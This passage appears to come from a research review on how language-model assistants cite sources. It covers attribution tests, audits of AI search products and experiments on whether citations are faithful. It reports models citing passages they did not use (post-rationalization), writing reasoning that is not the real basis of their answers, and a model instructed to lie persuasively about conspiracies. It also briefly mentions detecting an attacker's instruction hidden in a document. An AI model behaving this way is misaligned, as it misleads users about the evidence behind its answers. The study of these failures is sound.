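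The references let judges compare each claim with a passage instead of researching it themselves, which made their work easier and helped them agree with each other. Nakano and colleagues saw a risk that a model rewarded for convincing judges would learn to pick convincing passages, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also sometimes quoted unreliable pages. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely too much on the answers.

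Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made the evidence quicker to check. Their model, DeepMind's GopherCite, gave one exact quotation with each answer. Software sent the question to Google Search and put the resulting pages in front of the model. It could also restrict the model's choice of words so that the quotation matched a page exactly, which prevented invented quotations. The model wrote the answer first and the quotation second:

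p(answer, quotation | question, pages) = p(answer | question, pages) × p(quotation | answer, question, pages).

The second factor means that the model writes its answer first and then looks for a quotation to fit it. Menick and colleagues did not claim that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). GopherCite learned first from answers that met both criteria and then from a reward model trained on 33,242 rated pairs. In the final test, raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of 115 questions from Natural Questions and 67 percent of 121 questions from ELI5. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the rates rose to about 90 and 80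 percent. On Natural Questions, reference answers paired with human-selected Wikipedia passages met both criteria 83.5 percent of the time.

Many of GopherCite's supported answers were false on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 percent of the model's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format encouraged this mistake because few if any pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the model had little or nothing to quote in support of the true answer.

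Menick and colleagues described other limits of supporting quotations. The quoted page may be wrong. A model can quote one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it, or present one side of a dispute as settled. Some true statements also have no short quotation to support them. For example, supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require a list of every president's occupations.

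### What counts as support

Raters can disagree about whether a passage supports a statement, so they need a common rule. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one that later studies adopted. Under this rule, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]."

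In their example, the source says that George Harrison was born on February 25, 1943, and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a listener can work it out from the two dates, even though the source doesn't mention his age. In a conversation, an assistant might write only "he was 25 years old". The rater then has to use the earlier exchange to identify the person and the time before applying the test.

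How much a listener may add to the source is a matter of judgment. Suppose a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the assistant states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the source supports the statement only for someone who knows that these three films make up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their test. It takes the source as given, and they suggest measuring the source's quality separately. A strict rater might still reject the answer about Red Bull, because according to the page "wings" is only a slogan.

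### Precision and recall

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE. They used an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Given the cited passages and a sentence from the answer, it returns 1 if the passages imply the sentence and 0 if they do not. Two scores follow from these results:

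citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences

citation precision = citations that count / all citations.

A citation counts if its sentence has full support and the cited passage either supports the sentence on its own or is needed alongside the sentence's other citations to support it fully.

Take three invented passages:

- Passage A: "The Tessel Bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry."
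- Passage B: "Work on the Tessel Bridge began in 1928."
- Passage C: "The river Aune floods in most springs."

An assistant gives this four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tessel Bridge replaced a ferry. | A, C | yes | A |
| It opened four years after work on it began. | A, B | yes | A, B |
| It is the longest bridge on the Aune. | C | no | none |
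| It has a footpath. | none | no | none |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60 percent. Passages A and B both count for the second sentence because neither is enough alone. Passage C does not count for the first sentence because passage A supports it without C.

The sentence about the footpath may be true and correctly remembered, but it still lowers recall because the answer gives the reader nothing to check it against. The assistant could try to raise recall by citing every passage after every sentence, but that would lower precision. Neither score would change if passage A had the wrong year.

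Gao and colleagues found that the program agreed with human raters in 85.1 percent of cases on whether the citations fully supported a sentence and in 77.6 percent on whether a citation counted. The program has no category for partial support, which lowers its precision scores. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) report in *Citation Failure in LLMs* that the accuracy of such checkers can fall to about 50 percent on complicated evidence, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

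ALCE also tests a setup in which a model answers from memory and a search program adds citations afterward. The table compares this with the usual setup, in which ChatGPT gets five passages before it answers. ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions with several right answers. Correctness is the share of the expected facts that the answer contains.

| | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation recall | ELI5, correctness | ELI5, citation recall |
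|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages supplied | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| Memory, citations added later | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

On ELI5, answers from memory contained more of the expected facts than answers written with passages in the prompt, but had far less support. Gao and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. The answers from memory were often right but did not resemble any retrieved passage. A missing or poor citation is therefore weak evidence that a statement is false.

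High citation scores can be just as misleading. A system that copies the first passage it finds and cites it gets an almost perfect citation score, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. ALCE therefore also scores correctness and fluency. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted 12 studies that had reused the whole ALCE benchmark, more than for any other benchmark.

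### Audits of products

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) reported the first large audit of products, which covered four search engines that write answers with citations. They sent each engine 1,450 questions in February and March 2023, ranging from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Trained raters opened the cited pages and applied the "according to" test to each sentence. The last column gives the raters' average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the answer was helpful and informative.

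| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

On average, the citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence. Without YouChat, the first figure would be 65 percent.

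Raters tended to find the engines with less precise citations more useful. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, but it was calculated from only four averages, one for each engine, so it may not hold for other products. Liu and colleagues suggest that it arose because some engines copied more closely from web pages. Copied sentences almost always match their source but may not answer the question. For example, when Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were precise but its answer was of little use.

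In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, examined AI assistants' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and for opinions the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting.

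The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. An answer had a sourcing problem if the cited source did not support its claims, if it gave no source, or if it described its sources wrongly or too vaguely to verify. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each.

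Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio program as news and altered a quotation from it. Its link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

The EBU's figures may not apply to ordinary use. The questions asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which gave them an extra way to fail, and the raters worked for organizations with an interest in how assistants treat their reporting. In the BBC's share of the results, 37 percent of answers had a significant problem of some kind, down from 51 percent in its earlier study.

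In a 2026 audit for the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi examined AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's results page. Search Engine Land reported that Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85 percent of the answers were correct when Google used Gemini 2, and 91 percent after it switched to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent.

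Together, these figures give the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported:

Gemini 2: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.54

Gemini 3: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.40.

After the upgrade, users could therefore confirm a right answer through its links less often. Gemini 3 may have answered more questions from memory, or it may have chosen worse links. Longer answers could also explain the drop, since a single extra detail can leave an answer without full support. Google said the study had "serious holes".

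The three audits measured different things, so their rates cannot show a trend. Liu and colleagues counted sentences and single citations, the EBU counted whole answers, and Oumi's figures of 37 and 56 percent cover only correct answers. But in all three, a large share of the answers contained something their sources did not support.

### What readers do with citations

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to cited links, according to a survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how often they click or whether they compare the page with the answer.

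Readers who do not open a link can still see the source's name. A second survey, in Reeves' *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), suggests that they trust an answer about as much as the news brand it cites. Judging by the name can help readers reject unreliable sources. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported on citations to a source that a well-informed reader might reject by name alone. But the name can mislead readers when the assistant misuses a trusted source. Someone who trusts Radio France and didn't open the link would have taken Gemini's jokes about Musk for Radio France's reporting.

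Some people see no need to check AI answers. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately, rising to almost half among those under 35.

An assistant can also explain why a claim is true or false, which saves the reader from opening the source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge claims, and compared the help of a search engine with that of a language model that gave a verdict and explained it. The explanations helped when they were right, but people relied on them too much when they were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that an explanation may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when a mistake would be costly. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are not necessarily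 easier to notice.

Larger experiments suggest that people's impressions of an answer are a poor guide to its truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model substantially changed average belief in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the effect on belief.

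These experiments tested explanations and arguments, not citations. Neither varied the number of links under an otherwise identical answer, which would directly test whether the mere presence of citations raises trust. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations would make people trust WebGPT too much, but they had not tested this either.

### Which answers cost the most to check

Checking an answer takes time even when its links are good. Raters in Liu and colleagues' study spent about four minutes on each answer with citations, including the time spent rating its style and usefulness. Eisenstein and colleagues found that highlighting the relevant words saves only a little time.

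A statement without a source takes more work to check, because the reader has no starting point for the search. Buchmann and Gurevych point out that the reader must then either look for evidence or discard an answer that may be right. The reader can at least see that the citation is missing. Statements that something does not exist or never happened take the most work, because finding nothing in one place does not confirm them.

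Answers that combine several passages also take a lot of work to check, and models often cite only some of the passages. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004. A reader needs both documents to confirm the answer.

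To measure this, the researchers gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each and recorded which documents the models cited. They knew the right answers and the necessary documents in advance, so they did not need an entailment model. They also analyzed correct answers separately, because no citation can support a wrong one. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of the necessary documents they cited when their answer was correct.

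| Model | One document | Chain of facts from Wikipedia | Two facts from invented news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 49.1 | 61.4 |

When an answer depends on a single document, all but the smallest models almost always cite it correctly. But even GPT-5.2 left out about one in eight of the necessary documents when the answer required a chain of facts. Memory may be part of the reason. A model that already knows that Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo can answer without the document containing that fact, and may not cite it. That would fit the higher scores on questions about invented news, which no model could have memorized, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

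Software can repair some citations after the model has written its answer. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) compared each citation with the articles the search had found and corrected mismatches, which improved their system's overall accuracy score by a relative 15.46 percent. A corrected citation can give the reader a better passage to check, but the reader still has to understand it.

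Citations to technical texts are the hardest to check, because a reader can open the right page and still be unable to judge it. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), clinicians found invented or irrelevant citations in 40 to 80 percent of the relevant answers from general-purpose models. More than 40 percent of the papers cited by Claude and Gemini, and 25.5 percent of those cited by ChatGPT, could not be found in PubMed, a large database of medical research. OpenEvidence, a system made for medical questions, invented no citations. Newer models have since replaced all the general-purpose models tested.

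Some answers in the same study cited real papers about patients who did not quite match the question, such as people with ulcerative colitis when the question was about Crohn's disease. Both are inflammatory bowel diseases, so a patient who opened the link would find many of the expected words in the paper. This mismatch is harder to spot than an invented paper, which is fairly easy to detect because a search for its title finds nothing.

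The mismatch can also arise before the model writes anything. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that first classifies a patient's disease and then retrieves evidence for a written answer. If the classification was wrong, the answer could still agree with the evidence it cited, and comparing the two would not reveal the error because the evidence was about the wrong disease.

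Precise details can make a false answer more convincing to a layperson. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) includes a question about what the chemical database ChEMBL reports on the heart drug amiodarone and the protein EGFR. The right answer is that it reports nothing. Biomni, one of the systems tested, gave a concentration, a cell type and a database record number. The unit and cell type suited such an experiment, but the record did not exist.

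Automatic checking can reduce how much experts have to read. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 statements that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors, all small departures from the guidelines. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of 170, and another upgraded a Class IIa recommendation to Class I. A reader without medical training would be unlikely to notice either mistake.

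The researchers deliberately included some statements that a second checker had disputed. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 3.2 percent of all accepted statements were wrong (range 0.7 to 6.7 percent). The expert found errors in 27.3 percent of the disputed statements and 2.2 percent of those drawn at random, so a hospital with little expert time would do best to use it on the disputed ones.

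## Citing texts the model did not use, 2024 to 2026

A document can support an answer that the model did not draw from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement.

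Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If it recalls the answer and then looks for a document that agrees, it may cite the same document. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A model that looks only for the word "Berlin" may incorrectly cite the document on nightlife.

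A faithful answer and a correct but unfaithful one can look identical, so Wallat and colleagues proposed two conditions for a faithful citation. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way, such as from memory. If irrelevant documents are added, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. Testing the first condition requires knowing how the model reached its answer, so they tested the second.

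### Planting words in another passage

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model received five Wikipedia passages with each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. When asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

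The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage. They counted only cases in which the model repeated its original statement, because otherwise there was no matching citation to compare.

| Passage that received the words | Cases counted | Planted passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant passage the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

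Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, but their test doesn't support that claim. The figure is how often the model cited a passage that had been altered for the test, and its ordinary citations may be unfaithful more or less often. Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the altered passage without dropping a good one.

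The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), added a check on whether the planted passages could have supported the answers. For each case where the model had cited a planted passage, the researchers gave it only that passage. When the planted passages were relevant, the model produced the original statement in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had the documents it originally cited. Most planted passages therefore probably did not contain the claim.

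The same check gives a reason to doubt that the answer came from memory. A model that recalled "Carl Weathers" should be able to name him whichever passage it is given. But Command R+ may decline to answer from memory when its only passage is about Nixon, so the low rate at which it names him does not settle whether it used memory.

### A run without planting

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison with unplanted passages. They calculated

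attributable rate = p(passage cited | words planted) − p(passage cited | no words planted).

They also told the model to put exactly one citation after each sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original one to be cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

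For a passage the model had not cited, the citation rate without the planted words must be zero. Removing those words restores the original input, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so it would give its original answer, which did not cite the passage. For a random passage swapped in from another question, the researchers had to measure the rate, because the model might cite the passage even without planted words. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

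For a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the result depends on what is counted. On Natural Questions, the model cited the planted passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases (84 percent). Without planting, it cited the passage in all 69, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Planting lowered the rate by 16 points, so the 84 percent does not show widespread post-rationalization.

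A stricter score counts only citations attached to the sentence the words came from. By that score, the rate was close to zero without planting and rose by 10.6 to 19.7 points with it, depending on the dataset. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the particular statement, so the 100 percent control does not invalidate their 55 percent result. Their decision to leave out answers with changed wording matters more, because their highest rate would fall from 57 to 39 percent if none of those answers cited the planted passage.

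### Search agents rewarded for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, models trained to run their own searches before answering. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B, so any difference from that model must come from the later training, which mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference. The table shows how often (%) each model's citation moved to a relevant passage it had not cited before.

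| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did clearly better than the original model. The only difference unlikely to be due to chance is R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The researchers could not tell whether RAGTruth's rates were low because it uses web text, while the other three collections use Wikipedia, or because its answers are longer.

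The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, it would probably have detected a halving of the rate from 14 to 7 percent, but it could easily have missed a drop to 11. The agents also had to work in an unfamiliar way, using five fixed passages instead of running their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model. The agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

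The lack of improvement is not surprising, because an agent received the full reward for a right answer whichever passage it cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the end. A SQuAD system retrained in 2017 on passages with misleading last sentences seems to have learned to do this. Planting the words at random positions would make this shortcut harder to learn.

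### Matching words and remembering facts

If the model took its answer from the article about Heath Ledger and then looked for a passage with the same words to cite, the citation would move to the text about the cartoon, just as it would if the model had recalled the answer. Khan and Bhuyan mention another possibility, that the model was following instructions, since the planted words were in the passage. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A citation that follows planted words is good evidence of shallow matching, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from memory.

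To find out whether a model used a text it cites, researchers have to change the answer in the text, as in the earlier experiments on knowledge conflicts. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had models answer questions with citations, then replaced a value from the answer, such as a year, everywhere in the retrieved passages. The share of answers that repeated the old value, and so came from memory, rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B parameters) to 8.2 percent in the 7B model and 13.3 percent in the 14B model. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7 percent. Rates were about twice as high in an earlier version of the test, because it left the passages' titles unchanged and models could still read the old value there.

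The models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they answered from the text, so a citation gave almost no information about where an answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of its answers from memory and for 96 percent of its answers from the text. Llama did so for 94 percent of its answers from memory and 98 percent of those from the text.

An automatic entailment checker missed these cases, although a careful reader could have caught them because no passage still contained the remembered value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the checker gave remembered answers an average support score of 0.329, compared with 0.214 for answers from the text. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. But after the edit no passage agreed on the disputed value, so the checker must also have been bad at detecting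 changed dates. In ordinary use, even a perfect checker would miss most answers given from memory, because the remembered date usually matches the one in the passage.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of remembered answers was 4.6 percent after a change of 2 to 5 years, 8.2 percent after 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent after 120 to 200 years. The model may have taken its original answer from the passage and answered from memory only when the new date was implausible. A remembered answer to the edited passage therefore does not show that the original answer also came from memory.

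In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and wrote that the passage seemed to be wrong. This is more useful than giving only one date. The smaller Qwen models responded this way only once between them, and Llama did so five times.

### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to look inside Llama 3.1 8B for signs that it places citations by matching words. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

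After the answer, the model could either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket in each run. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and calculated

score = (preference after copying − preference with unrelated document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with unrelated document).

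If the preference is −4 with the unrelated document, 4 with the relevant one and 0 after copying, the score is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, which means the copied values restored half of the tendency to cite.

The evidence for name matching comes from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but copying the internal values for that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Those values seem to record that the name has already appeared in the document. Van Dort and Heuss had expected the values at the answer, "Kampala", to be among the most decisive if the citation depended on using the document to construct the answer, but they were not.

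Many parts of the model contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore most of it. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20 percent brought back over 90 percent of missing citations, and weakening others by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. Adjusting these parts can control whether the model cites, but strengthening them does not make a citation more faithful. Across the full set of questions, strengthening them also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents.

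Name matching looked more reliable in this experiment than it would in ordinary use. The document that named Uganda also contained the answer, and the unrelated document contained neither, so a model could cite correctly by checking only for the name. A document that names Uganda without giving the answer, such as one stating that Uganda exports coffee, would show whether the model also checks for the answer. The researchers studied one model with short documents and did not trace how it produced its answers. Their suggestion that answering and citing run in parallel is plausible, but testing it would require tracing both processes.

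### Measuring which passage changed the answer

Software can test whether a model used a passage by measuring how much less probable the answer becomes without it, rather than relying on the model's own citations. Removing one passage at a time fails when two contain the same fact, because the model can still get it from the other. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes related problems with repeated text, such as methods that split credit for the answer between copies or give duplicates too much.

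ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random sets of sentences, so that some runs omit both copies. After each run it records the probability p of the original answer, then fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Having so few nonzero scores let the researchers analyze a text of 98 sentences with just 32 runs. When they hid an attacker's instruction in a document, the method ranked it the most influential sentence more than 95 percent of the time.

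MIRAGE, from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works word by word. It first compares the model's probabilities for each word of the answer with and without the passages, using

shift = Σ p(word | with passages) × log [p(word | with passages) / p(word | without passages)],

where the sum runs over all candidate words. For each word with a large shift, it finds the word the model would have preferred without the passages. It then calculates which parts of the passages most affect the choice between the two and cites the documents they come from.

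In one example, a model cited a document for the claim that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. According to the document, the code only stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. An entailment program marked the citation as supported, while MIRAGE found no passage that had influenced the statement. On a test in five languages, MIRAGE matched human labels in about 83 percent of cases without tuning. But the labels recorded whether a passage supported the answer, so this agreement is evidence that the citations are correct, not that the model used the cited passages.

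Both methods have trouble when the model could have given the same answer from memory. Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year the Tessel Bridge opened, and the model has to choose between 1932 and one other year. With the passage, it gives 1932 a probability of 0.95. If the probability without the passage is 0.1, the shift is about 2.0. If the model already knows the date and gives it a probability of 0.9 without the passage, the shift is only about 0.02. The model may have copied the year from the passage in both cases, but MIRAGE would probably not cite the passage in the second. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to attribute a remembered statement to no part of the text, but it can do the same with a statement the model read in the text and also knew.

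Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after extra training. They ran ContextCite and three similar methods on both versions of Llama 3 8B and compared which passages ranked highest. Agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still does so after training. But the change might be accurate, since a model that has learned the fact may use the passage less. Either way, software that drops low-scoring passages could discard the evidence the user needs.

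Abbas and colleagues compared ten such methods on their edited passages, where the source of each answer was known. They scored each method by how often it ranked a remembered answer as more suspicious than one from the text, so guessing would score 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. Comparing the probabilities of the disputed word with and without the passages did best, at 0.79 on average. Most of that signal came from the probabilities without the passages, so the method mainly detects what the model had learned before it was given the text.

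A score of 0.79 is also too low to be much use when remembered answers are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers come from memory, and a detector flags 70 percent of those and 25 percent of the rest. It would flag 56 remembered answers and 230 answers that came from the text, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and it may contain a sentence such as "Document 2 gives the year as 1932". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model may have settled on its answer before it writes the first step, so such a sentence is not necessarily a better record than a citation, even though it comes before the answer. The paper tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer stays the same from some point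 on, the steps after that point probably had no effect on it. They can still describe accurately how the model reached the answer, so the test does not prove that the reasoning is false.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favored one answer, they mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Models are likely to have such strong preferences on well-known facts, where a user would also most want to know whether the model used the document.

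Models sometimes write reasoning that cannot be the real basis of their answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalization and suspect that a bias toward "yes" or "no" decided the answer. The rate of such rationalization was as high as 13 percent in one production model, but was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

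The low rates are encouraging, but this test catches only contradictions. If a model recalls the year 1932 from memory and writes that it found the year in Document 2, it will do so consistently, and a pair of reversed questions would not reveal the mistake. To check whether the model used the source it names, researchers would have to edit the text in the same way as they would to check a citation.

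*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studied the reasoning that models write after being told the right answer. This reasoning often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the models could answer correctly on their own. The models left out key facts, followed faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving them the evidence helped a lot on one test and less consistently on another. A model that can give the right answer may therefore be unable to justify it. The study did not examine which source the models had used, and some explanations that differed from the reference may have been valid.

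### When a correct citation is enough

One can object that faithfulness does not matter to a reader who opens the source. If someone asks about the notice period in a contract and the cited clause gives three months, then "three months" is the right answer, even if the model guessed it because most contracts have that period. The planting experiments do not refute this objection, because the cartoon summary is an incorrect citation for Heath Ledger's role and a careful reader would reject it. Khan and Bhuyan worry that the reader will find the planted words there and feel reassured, but the reader would have to accept half a sentence at the end of an unrelated plot.

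The objection is convincing for a single, easily understood statement whose source the reader opens. But most users say they do not open sources, and those who do may be unable to judge a technical one. Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine, people need to be able to rely on the source's credibility instead. That only makes sense if the answer came from the source. A patient's trust in a cardiology guideline is of little use if the model recalled a dose from elsewhere and then found a sentence in the guideline that seemed to match.

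A correct citation can also be one-sided, as Menick and colleagues warned. A model that starts with a remembered answer may cite only the study that agrees with that answer, and the reader would notice only by looking at the uncited documents.

Faithfulness matters most in systems whose documents change. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant on its current guidelines and finds that every citation is correct. The test would not reveal whether some answers came from memory. When the hospital later changes a dose, the assistant may keep giving the old one and cite the new guideline for it, as the models did after Abbas and colleagues edited the passages. The hospital could check for this in advance by changing some doses in a test copy and seeing whether the answers change too.

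Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from memory, it should either omit the citation or cite "model memory". This would help readers but lower the system's citation recall, while citing a matching passage would raise it. The model would also need a reliable way to tell which source it had used. If Llama's decision to cite depends largely on whether a familiar name is present, its use of the "model memory" label could be just as superficial.
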